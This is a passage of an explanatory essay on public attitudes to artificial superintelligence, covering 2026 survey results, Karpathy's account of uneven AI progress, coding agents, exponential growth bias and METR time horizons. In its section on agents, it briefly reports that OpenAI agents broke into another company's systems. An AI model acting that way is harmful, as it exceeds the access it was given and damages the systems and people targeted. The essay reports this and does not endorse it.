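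The full results from Pew Research Center (2026) put the "one in ten" figure lower, at 8%. Chatbots were the most common answer, though far short of a majority. Another 7% said images and videos, 6% generative AI or large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), 3% search engines and 2% virtual assistants. With chatbots, these products come to 47%. Others mentioned scams, medicine or social media, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents. Another 16% gave answers that fitted none of the categories, and 8% gave no answer.

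People who think first of a product outnumber those who think first of robots or films by about six to one. But a first answer leaves out other things people associate with AI. The Minnesota truck driver who told the AP about killer machines from a film had talked about jobs first, so in this survey he might have said "driverless trucks". The 8% is therefore a minimum for the share of people whose idea of AI owes something to films. The word "type" may also have led more people to name products, because it prompts them to name a kind of thing rather than a hope or a fear.

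In the same survey, 49% of adults said they ever use a chatbot and 51% said they don't, so about half the public cannot be judging AI by a chatbot they use. Among the non-users, 45% gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy as a major reason, and two-thirds thought they were unlikely to use one within a year. Many of them encounter AI elsewhere. Sixty per cent of all adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults read those without using a chatbot. Many people also follow AI in the news, as the polls of September 2026 showed.

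If "what they watch" includes the news, the first premise is true but weak, because people have few other sources for their idea of AI. The campaigners' argument also depends on the claim that the AI people meet is a poor guide to the AI that exists.

### How clever people think AI is

In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than various kinds of people and public figures. It reported the results mainly as net scores, the percentage who said AI was better minus the percentage who said it was worse. For the average person, 33% said better and 29% said worse, which gives +4. This score leaves out the 25% who said the two were about the same and the roughly 13% who gave none of these answers. A net score near zero can therefore mean that the public is evenly split or that almost everybody sees no difference.

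| AI's thinking compared with | Net score |
|---|---|
| A toddler | +45 |
| An elementary school student | +40 |
| Joe Biden | +34 |
| Donald Trump | +33 |
| A high school student | +27 |
| Barack Obama | +10 |
| The average person | +4 |
| A computer programmer | +2 |
| A college professor | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist | −4 |

The poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the differences between its results for the average person, the programmer and the professor are too small to be reliable. Some of the answers also reflect politics. AI scored +13 against Democrats and +15 against Republicans, but only +4 against the average person. About 95% of Americans support or lean towards one of the two parties, so it is hard to see how the average American could think so much better than both groups.

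The toddler does surprisingly well against AI, given that no toddler can multiply or summarize a contract. Some respondents presumably believe that what AI does isn't thinking. The list of public figures also included "you", and more respondents rated AI's thinking above their own than below it. Many people already seem to accept that a machine can be cleverer than they are. An ASI would also have to be much cleverer than Tyson.

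Ratings also depend on the kind of thinking. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% rated AI better than humans and 18% worse. The split was 33% to 28% on complex reasoning and 25% to 37% on creativity. For all three, people who use AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans than people who rarely or never use it, but YouGov's article does not give the size of this difference.

The public's estimate of AI's ability has been rising towards the human level without going much past it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on a survey with Bentley University, compares answers from 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI worse than people fell by 7 percentage points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. In each case, the share who thought AI about as good as people grew. The share who thought it better rose only for help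 with homework, from 26% to 29%.

Gallup's tasks did not include programming, where AI has improved most. An older YouGov survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to compare AI with professionals at creating software, and 29% said AI was better, 27% said it was worse and 20% weren't sure. AI got its best rating for translation (42% better, 22% worse), which anyone who has used a phone to translate a menu can judge, whereas few people can judge software.

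### Why users disagree

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, argued that people who disagree about how good AI is are often judging different systems. He was responding to a claim on X that awe at AI depends on how much a person uses it to write code.

Karpathy argued that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year, seen it make silly mistakes and let that settle their opinion. Others had watched clips of its voice mode fumbling simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash, when the car has to be there to be washed. As The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarizes, he contrasted these people with professionals in programming, mathematics and research. The professionals were using the latest models of that spring, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking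 and Claude Opus 4.6, inside Codex and Claude Code, programs that let a model work as an agent on a user's files. He said that such a system could spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base, or find and exploit security holes.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, explained why the voice clips were so misleading. People expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one, but OpenAI's voice mode ran on "a much older, much weaker model" (Willison, 2026). When a user asked how recent its knowledge was, it answered April 2024, two years out of date. Models are sometimes wrong about themselves, so its reply is not conclusive, but it is consistent with the quality of the voice mode's other answers.

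Karpathy also argued that a newer model would not be enough to change these people's minds. Even someone who paid $200 a month for the best model would see little of the recent progress if they used it for advice or help with a letter, because the largest gains have come in technical work. He gave two reasons why the gains were largest there.

The first is a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A company has the model attempt a problem many times. A program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that passed. For code, the checker can run a set of tests. For mathematics, it can compare the answer with the correct one. A model can practise this way an enormous number of times without anyone reading its work. There is no such checker for a letter of condolence, because a person has to read it and two readers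 may disagree about whether it is good.

The second reason is that businesses pay well for coding and other technical work, so AI companies assign the largest part of their teams to it.

This is one explanation of why AI ability is jagged. But Karpathy's most quotable example, in which voice mode fails while Codex succeeds, does not show that any one system is jagged, because it compares two different models, one of them old. The distinction matters for correcting the public's impression, since people who have only used an old model can try a new one. There is no such easy remedy for people who already use the best model to plan dinners, because dinner planning is not where it has improved most.

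Most people's use seems to be of this second kind. In the Pew Research Center survey, 86% of chatbot users said they used chatbots to search for information, 51% for fun, 42% for medical advice and 40% for diet and fitness information. Karpathy named search and advice among the areas with less noticeable progress. Among employed users, 63% used chatbots for work tasks, but most of those jobs are not in programming or mathematics.

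Karpathy based his argument on posts in his X feed, which don't represent the public. YouGov's finding about heavy and light users is consistent with his argument but doesn't show which models the two groups had in mind. He also left out the half of the population that doesn't use chatbots, whose opinions can't come from a recent disappointment with one. Still, his explanation of why progress is uneven doesn't depend on his feed, and work by agents in 2026 supports it.

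### What agents did in 2026, and who uses them

One well-documented case is Liquid, software that Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop company Shopify, first wrote in 2005. It builds web pages by filling templates with data, and hundreds of programmers have worked on it since. In March 2026 Lütke set an agent to make it faster. He wrote a file of instructions and a short program that ran Liquid's tests and measured its speed. The agent thought of possible improvements and tried them one at a time, using the program to check after each change whether Liquid still worked and had become faster. Willison reported that after two days and about 120 experiments, Liquid was 53% faster at its main job and made 61% fewer requests for memory. The 53% comes from the same measurement that the agent was trying to improve, so the gain for actual shops may be smaller. Willison still thought it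 "truly impressive" for software that so many people had already tuned. He gave much of the credit to Liquid's 974 automatic tests, without which the agent could not have known whether it had broken something.

Lütke had adapted Karpathy's autoresearch method, in which an agent runs hundreds of experiments, largely by itself, to find better ways of training a small language model called nanochat. Karpathy wrote nanochat in 2025 and said that October that coding agents had been "net unhelpful" on the project. Five months later he had agents doing research on it. A less welcome example came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, something Karpathy had said in April that such agents could do.

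Few people have seen anything like this firsthand, although most have used some kind of AI. Estimates of use vary with the question. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) counts anyone who used an AI platform in the past week, while YouGov (2026) reports how many people use AI regularly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, classes people as heavy users if they used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* (2026), from Consumer Edge, a company that sells consumer spending data, measures paid use from card payments. The research organization Epoch AI (2026) tracked the use of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, over three surveys.

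| US adults in 2026 who | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Used an AI platform in the past week (May) | 65% | SSRS |
| Ever use a chatbot (February) | 49% | Pew Research Center |
| Were heavy users of AI (June–July) | 34% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Use a chatbot at least once a day (February) | 24% | Pew Research Center |
| Use AI regularly (February) | 23% | YouGov |
| Pay for AI by consumer card, among those with incomes of $150,000 or more (January–March) | about 5% | Consumer Edge |
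| Used Claude in the past week (March–April) | 3.0% to 4.4% | Epoch AI |

The figure for paid use leaves out subscriptions that employers buy, so the true share is higher, at least among office workers. The measured figure was 2.6 percentage points lower in the lowest income group. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that paid subscribers were substantially more likely to use AI in their jobs than people on free plans, as one would expect from Karpathy's account.

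Good figures for agents are harder to find. The share of people who use Claude is a rough guide, since Claude Code is one of the best-known agents. But many people use Claude as an ordinary chatbot, and people who use OpenAI's Codex probably count as ChatGPT users. In the first of Epoch AI's three surveys, which Ipsos (2026) carried out in early March, 31% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude. Even if all the Claude users had been running agents, they would have been a small minority.

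The people who issue warnings about superintelligence and the people who hear them are having increasingly different experiences of AI. Use of agents is growing rapidly at the companies that build AI. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* (5 October 2026) reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Among the public, the share of heavy users in the Annenberg surveys fell from 38% in February and March to 34% in June and July.

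### Whether better acquaintance would produce belief

The reaction to OpenClaw is weak evidence that most people would take ASI more seriously if they spent a week with a frontier agent. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and instruct by text message, caused a stir in early 2026. Karpathy passed on the suggestion that it did so because it gave a large number of non-technical people their first experience of the latest agents. But people who set up an agent on their own computer are already enthusiasts.

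Comparisons between heavy users and everyone else have the same weakness. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next ten years, and 29% expected a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. Use may make people more optimistic, or optimists may use AI more. Age or job could also affect both use and optimism.

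The spring results suggest that at least some of the gap comes from people sorting themselves into users and non-users according to their opinion of AI. In spring, heavy users had a net score of −11 on the same question and non-users −35, a gap of 24 points. By summer the gap was 45 points, although opinion in the whole sample had hardly moved and most of the respondents were the same people. The share of non-users had also grown from 16% to 21%. If some people with a low opinion of AI stopped using it, they would have raised the users' score and lowered the non-users' without changing their minds. The summer survey included only 253 non-users, however, so part of the shift may be chance. Sorting could also explain why heavy users in the YouGov poll thought more highly of AI's abilities, because people who get poor answers tend to stop using it.

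Americans have become less enthusiastic about AI as its use has spread, which suggests that use by itself doesn't make people enthusiastic. According to Gallup, the share who consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the last year. Much else happened in that time, so this doesn't show that knowing AI better makes people dislike it.

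None of these questions is about superintelligence. A contented heavy user may think that ASI is close, or may expect AI to remain just a good tool. The American and Swedish surveys that did ask about it give mixed evidence on whether people who know more about AI take the idea of superhuman AI more seriously. A better test would give a random half of a sample access to a frontier agent for a month, then ask everyone the same questions about ASI.

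People who know agents well also know their failures. In October 2025 Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that agents could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern because "they just don't work". They could not remember what they had been told, among other shortcomings, and he thought fixing them all would take about a decade. While he was writing nanochat, agents had kept misreading his code as if it followed the patterns most common on the internet. By February 2026, as Willison recorded, he was saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with a number of caveats. His forecast of a decade had been about agents that could replace an employee, not only write code, so this was not a full retraction. But it shows that even an expert's impression can go out of date within months, and that knowing the best systems well can lead someone to think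 human-level AI is still a long way off.

Using the best agent for a month wouldn't show anyone an ASI either. The Liquid agent's work was impressive but easy to understand. One of its improvements was to prepare the text of the numbers from 0 to 999 in advance, so that Liquid didn't have to create it each time, and any competent programmer can see why that helps. The agent's work stands out for its speed and persistence, with 120 ideas tried in two days. In Bostrom's terms, this is a faint hint of speed superintelligence in one narrow field, not of quality superintelligence. Lütke also chose the goal and supplied the means of measuring success. Even superhuman programming would not by itself amount to ASI.

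Anyone who believes in ASI because of today's AI is therefore assuming that the improvement will continue, go well past the human level, and spread from fields where a program can check the answers to fields where none can, such as strategy and persuasion. Karpathy's argument is awkward for campaigners. If AI has improved most where checking is easy, that helps to explain why the public underrates it, but it is also a reason to doubt that the improvement will spread. The Decoder raised the open question of whether general intelligence can emerge from language models or whether companies can only tune them for particular fields. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would extend the training method to every field, but nothing concrete had appeared by April 2026.

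A believer in ASI can reply that AI research is partly checkable. Autoresearch works because agents can measure whether a change to nanochat's training improves its score. Agents that became very good at such research might find ways to train models in fields that have no checker, which would be a version of I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. But nanochat is a very small model, and a basic version costs about $100 to train. Only a few companies can afford to test whether improvements that agents find on it also work on a frontier model.

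## Misjudging how fast AI improves

Someone who knows what AI can do today still has to guess what it will do in three years. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as savings do at compound interest. People who estimate such growth by intuition usually guess far too low, a mistake psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. If people make the same mistake about AI, they may expect ASI much too late, so the bias could explain public indifference even among people who can picture ASI well.

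### What the experiments found

In one of the first experiments on the subject, *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria showed people an index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so if the growth continued, the answer would be about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants predicted less than half of that.

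Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restated the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria had used to describe the error:

actual growth: y = e^(bx)

growth as people continue it: y = (α × e^(βb))^x

Here x is the number of years, b sets how fast the quantity really grows, and β is the share of b that people take into account. α varies from person to person but is usually close to 1. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 would multiply by 1.2 each year instead of 2.7 and predict about 400. With a β of 0.04, they would predict about 180. This suggests that charts may not convey the speed of AI progress well.

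Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that a longer record doesn't help people predict exponential growth. It does help to present the growth as a decline. When Timmers and Wagenaar asked students in Utrecht to continue series that fell exponentially, about a quarter of them answered correctly. Many rising trends can be presented this way. For example, a newspaper can report how much petrol a dollar still buys instead of how much prices have gone up. The falling series is easier to continue because it can't go below zero and has already covered most of the distance there.

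The bias also seems to cost people money. In *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (2007), the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman used a 1983 US survey that asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. Respondents estimated the total they would repay and the interest rate this implied. A total of $1,200 implies an annual rate of about 35%, rather than the obvious answer of 20%, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and has the full $1,000 only at the start. More than 90% of respondents underestimated the rate. Households with larger errors paid 3 to 4 percentage points more in interest on loans from lenders that regulators watched only loosely, but not significantly more on other loans.

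Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households also borrow more and save less, after controlling for many other differences between households. These are correlations, and the furniture question measures the bias only indirectly, because someone can get it wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks as it is repaid, even if they understand exponential growth.

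During the COVID-19 pandemic, the same mistake could affect people's health. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele surveyed 459 students at Swiss universities, none studying science or engineering (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Each student read one of four versions of a scenario in which a country had 974 cases of a disease, and was asked to answer without a calculator.

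| How the case count grows | Question | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 26% a day | How many cases in 30 days? | About 1 million | 15,000 |
| Doubles every 3 days | How many cases in 30 days? | About 1 million | 256,000 |
| By 26% a day | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days |
| Doubles every 3 days | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days |

All four versions describe practically the same epidemic, but the median answer was exactly right only when the question was about time. When the question was about cases, the median was too low by a factor of about 4 among people given the doubling time and more than 60 among those given the growth rate. Even on the questions about time, 42% of those given the growth rate and 21% of those given the doubling time wrongly thought that reaching a million cases would take longer than 30 days. Knowing about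 the bias didn't protect students from it. Schonger and Sele showed in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) that the bias was also more common when the disease spread faster. Ninety per cent underestimated growth of 26% a day, compared with 65% for growth of 9%.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested whether correcting the mistake changes opinions. They first asked Americans how many coronavirus cases the country had had on each of the previous five days. People underestimated the growth by 46% on average. They guessed too high for the early days, so they had not simply thought the virus was rare. Conservatives made the error more than liberals.

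In another experiment, half the participants read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people overlook how the spread speeds up. They then supported social distancing more than the other half. A third experiment gave everyone the doubling time and asked for the number of cases 15 days ahead. Participants who estimated it in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated it all at once, and they also supported distancing more.

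This suggests that a better sense of growth can change what people want from their government. But most earlier attempts to correct the bias had failed, and Lammers and colleagues thought theirs might have worked because the virus was a personal threat and constantly in the news. Most people don't feel personally threatened by ASI or see constant news about it.

### Doubling hours and adding points

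Take an AI system with a time horizon of one hour, meaning that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. Someone who sees it go from one hour to two in the first four months might expect it to gain another hour every four months after that.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Adding 1 hour every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 1 hour |
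| After 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| After 2 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |
| After 3 years | 512 hours | 10 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 512 hours is about three months of work, while 10 hours is one long day. The table illustrates the error and is not a forecast. Following the Swiss result, a speaker could also ask how long the horizon will take to reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The answer is just under two and a half years.

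The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and then has the models attempt them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR has since put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear from these tests whether the newest models are on, above or below the trend.

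Estimates of the doubling time also vary. METR's January figures give 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put it at 4.2 months for a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. Starting from one hour, three years of doubling every 196 days gives about 48 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives about 5,000. Two experts who understand exponential growth can therefore differ by a factor of about 100, while the person in the table who adds instead of doubling is off by a factor of about 50.

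Another measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combines the results of many tests into one score. The best model's score has risen steadily since 2024, by about 14 to 16 points a year, after slower growth before then. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the record was 125.8 with GPT-4, 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 150 with GPT-5. It reached 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Epoch AI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*.

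The two measures are compatible. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, Epoch's index rose by 24 points while METR's horizon grew about sixtyfold, which is nearly six doublings, or about four points per doubling. Decibels work similarly, in that adding 10 decibels multiplies a sound's power by ten. Someone who expects the same amount of progress every year will be roughly right about Epoch's index but will badly underestimate METR's horizon.

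Whether AI is improving "exponentially" depends on the measure, and intelligence has no natural unit that would make one measure the right one. Bostrom's claim that a self-improving system could grow exponentially more intelligent is ambiguous for the same reason. For most listeners, the practical consequences matter more than the shape of the curve, and hours of work are easier to relate to than index points. But METR's tasks cover only part of what people do, and a system with a 5,000-hour time horizon in programming would not necessarily be an ASI.

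None of the growth-bias experiments described here concerned AI, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one on AI progress. The result might well differ. Wagenaar's participants had the numbers in front of them, while hardly anyone outside the field has seen METR's. People who judge progress by a chatbot they tried a year ago are working from an outdated starting point, which is a different mistake from misjudging growth. Half of the Americans in FLI's survey expected superhuman AI within five years, which doesn't look like a simple underestimate. A direct test would show people METR's early results, ask some to estimate the time horizon three years later and others to estimate when it would reach one month, then ask everyone about ASI.

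### Why the future seems remote, or familiar

An event can also feel remote to people who correctly estimate when it will happen. Psychological distance is how far away something seems in time, place, social relation or likelihood. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed the best-known theory of it, proposed that people think about distant things in general terms and about near ones in detail. For example, someone might think of a wedding next year as a celebration, but think about shoes and parking if the wedding is on Saturday.

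ASI is hypothetical, and most of the Swedes who expected it thought it was more than ten years away. People may therefore hold sincere opinions about it that never affect their plans. The Ohio voter thinks ASI is possible but does nothing about it. Its remoteness would explain her inaction better than growth bias does, because she has no date in mind. A threat can also stop seeming remote quickly. In January 2020, most Americans saw the coronavirus as foreign news, but by the end of March only one in four opposed social distancing.

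People who can't assess AI themselves may look at how the companies building it behave. These companies put advertisements in chatbots, take a cut of online shopping and hire sales staff. People may conclude that the companies wouldn't bother with this if they really expected to have a machine within a few years that could invent a hundred new medicines. This is a reasonable way to judge a claim one can't check, and the technology industry has earned some of the suspicion. The investor Vinod Khosla said in 2017 that radiologists would be obsolete in five years, but hospitals still employ them.

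But a company that sees a 50% chance of ASI within five years needs a business for the other 50%. Advertising can also pay for larger models, and investors who don't believe in ASI can understand the revenue. The advertisements suggest that the companies are uncertain about when ASI will arrive, but they don't show that it is far off. Several of the companies' leaders also called for a slowdown in 2026, which is not normal business behavior.

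Some people who worry about ASI think the problem is a wider habit of expecting the future to resemble the present. They say educated Americans today regard predictions of radical change as naive, but people in the early twentieth century were less prone to this habit. Someone who was 50 in 1945 had seen centuries-old empires collapse and cars, radio and tanks arrive. Serious people talked about abolishing war, and in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week within a century. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill pressed the British navy to switch from coal to oil because he could see where ship technology was going.

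This argument has some merit. A washing machine saved a family hours of hard labour every week, and few later inventions have changed daily life so visibly. But the evidence consists mostly of famous people's predictions, the ones historians remember are not a fair sample, and nobody was polling the public in 1910. People today also predict upheaval, from climate collapse to the end of American democracy, and most Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. People may also have become more sceptical for good reason, since earlier predictions of an end to war and a 15-hour working week have not come true.

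### Whether the trend will continue

Correcting growth bias makes a forecast more accurate only if the growth continues, and early in the coronavirus pandemic it soon slowed. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the total would have passed the country's whole population in early May. It was actually a little over one million, largely because people stayed at home. A forecast that added 25,000 cases a day, roughly the rate at the end of March, would have been nearly right.

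The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point about AI in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He compared the regular gains from making models larger to Moore's law, the repeated doubling of transistors on a chip, which held for decades but is not a law of nature. Epoch's index shows no wall so far, having risen by about 40 points since GPT-4. But his warning that such trends can end still applies, because no theory predicts how long this one will last. In September 2026, he still disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

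In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked for signs that AI was already speeding up its own development, and read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, this matters more for ASI than a slowdown in another skill would, because I. J. Good's argument depends on machines getting better at designing machines. But a flat result over a short period could also mean that the tasks require several abilities at once, and that scores will jump once AI has the last of them.

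In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (autumn 2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport objected to the way people talk about ASI. He was responding to an interview in which Yudkowsky explained why superintelligent machines would be disastrous but, according to Newport, never explained how anyone would build them. Newport imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference spending an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, when the audience would first want to know why the speaker thought anyone was about to clone one.

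Newport also offered an explanation for the omission. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had spent years working out what would happen *if* superintelligence existed. When ChatGPT appeared and anything seemed possible, many people in their circle began to ask what would happen *when* it existed, without adding an argument that it would. Newport wrote that, when pressed, they fall back on the intelligence explosion. He called this a sleight of hand, since nobody knew how to make an AI that could build a new, cutting-edge AI by itself, and the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations.

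The claim about coding models was soon out of date. Within months, Karpathy said that coding agents had begun to work, and Lütke's agent had made Liquid faster. But making a program faster is a long way from designing a better AI, so the gap Newport pointed out remained, though it was smaller.

A safety researcher who himself doubts that language models will lead to ASI posted the most substantial reply under Newport's essay. He asked Newport to choose between three positions. If Newport thinks ASI is impossible, he should say so and explain why, given that human brains already do things far beyond today's AI through physical processes that engineers might one day copy and speed up. If he thinks it is possible but certainly more than 20 years away, he is making a very confident forecast about a field that has changed beyond recognition in the past 20 years. If he thinks it might arrive within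 20 years, it is reasonable to discuss it now, because people plan that far ahead for their pensions.

He also changed the dinosaur analogy. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and some founders of the field warned that success could kill everyone, it would be sensible to discuss fences without waiting for proof of disaster.

This is a good answer to the question in Newport's title, but it leaves a much weaker case for urgency. The researcher agreed with Newport that ASI was not imminent and considered any probability from 20% to 80% reasonable for the next 20 years. Another commenter pointed out that experts had been similarly confident about self-driving cars and fusion power, and that a process can be physical without anyone knowing how to copy it. He supported a worldwide ban on superintelligence but thought it would be much harder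 to win support for a ban on better language models, because people would lose something they were close to having. The dispute over extrapolation therefore affects policy as well as dates. Someone who thinks the next few doublings could lead to ASI has a reason to stop them now, while someone who thinks ASI needs a discovery nobody has made can wait for signs of it.

Newport's objection suggests another reason an audience might dismiss ASI. Listeners who have heard only about the consequences may picture them clearly and still not believe in them, because nobody has explained how they could happen. Explaining the steps from today's agents to ASI, including the ones nobody knows how to take, would address their doubt better than a more vivid description of the outcome.

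## Why a mind above our own is hard to picture

People can picture something clearly without believing in it, as Newport's imagined audience does with the cloned dinosaur, and they can believe in something they cannot picture. In 1641 the philosopher René Descartes gave the example of a polygon with a thousand sides. Anyone who tries to visualize it gets a vague, roundish shape that could equally represent one with ten thousand sides. Yet the idea is clear, and a schoolchild can work out that the polygon's angles add up to 179,640 degrees.

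ASI may be similar. To picture it, people would need a detailed idea of what it would say, invent or do. Grasping that it is possible is much easier, because most people can follow I. J. Good's definition of a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Whether they also think it likely should depend on evidence about computers, not on mental images. The campaigners' second premise is that people's idea of AI does not include a mind above ours. This is probably true if it means that people can't picture such a mind, but probably false if it means that they can't grasp that one is possible.

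A YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026 is weak evidence against their third premise, that people discount what they cannot picture. It found that 65% of Americans agreed that AI will let people do things in ways nobody can yet imagine, a claim YouGov adapted from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. So most people say they expect something from AI that they cannot picture. The evidence is weak because a new way of doing things could be minor, such as a better way to book a flight. In the same poll, 22% agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI), everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. But people who disagreed may still think ASI is possible, likely and very dangerous, and doubt only that it would kill everyone.

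### The scale from the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks people misjudge intelligence because they measure it on too short a scale. In lectures, he often drew a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, which seems to cover everything because people deal socially only with other humans. He then drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein crowded together near the left and a long empty stretch to their right. He argued in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain, with a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that a chimpanzee could not tell which was which. Bostrom used a version of the same scale. Brundage reports that Bostrom thinks humans are the dumbest animals capable of building a global community, rather than the pinnacle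 of evolution.

At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with the longer line and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, partly because Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes.

Part of their disagreement is over what the line measures. Any two people are close together if it measures differences in brain design, but if it measures achievement in physics, most people have achieved nothing and Einstein is far away from them. Yudkowsky's list of brain parts doesn't help him much, because chimpanzees have all three. But the comparison with chimpanzees does show that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference in ability, which is what his argument requires.

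There is some evidence that people think of gifted humans when they judge machines. In the spring YouGov poll, 43% said AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than humans' and 17% said they were better. When YouGov asked in July about "the average person" instead, about as many people said AI was better as said it was worse. The polls were weeks apart and the questions differed in other ways, but "humans" seems to make people think of someone cleverer than average. Researchers could test this directly by showing people a long line representing intelligence, with a mouse and an average adult marked on it, and asking them to add Einstein and the cleverest thing that could exist.

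The longer line isn't evidence that anything could exist on its right-hand side, but Yudkowsky gave reasons to think something could. Evolution shaped human brains for tasks like hunting and arguing over food, and a brain with trillions of synapses firing still struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers. He also calculated that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day could have 5,760 a month. That assumes each insight can follow the last without failed attempts or new data in between, but in practice insights usually depend on such things.

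Games provide better evidence. People have studied Go for many centuries and pass on what they learn. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became vastly better than any human, according to Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) quotes Ke Jie, one of the greatest human players, who said after facing an earlier version of the program that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go." In Go, at least, it was possible to play far better than the best humans, and they did not know how much better.

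In other respects, there may be less room for improvement above human intelligence. Yoshua Bengio has suggested that intelligence might hit a wall of complexity, partly because whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours and are not superintelligent. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, has proposed a different kind of limit. According to Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet regards intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into an ability to handle new situations. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because there is a limit and humans are already fairly close to it. Machines may have more speed and memory, but people can get most of those benefits from tools.

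Towell replied that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still relate only about seven of them at a time. He gave the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes from thousands of interactions at once. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool that biologists use. Towell also accepted as evidence for Chollet that people scored about 85% on the original version of Chollet's reasoning test, while AI scored much less. That evidence is now out of date, because the ARC Prize Foundation reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%. The new score does not refute Chollet, because he defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, and a model learns from far more data than any person sees. But even if he is right about efficiency, ASI could still be possible, since a mind as efficient as ours and ten thousand times faster would be a speed superintelligence.

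### Whether intelligence has a scale

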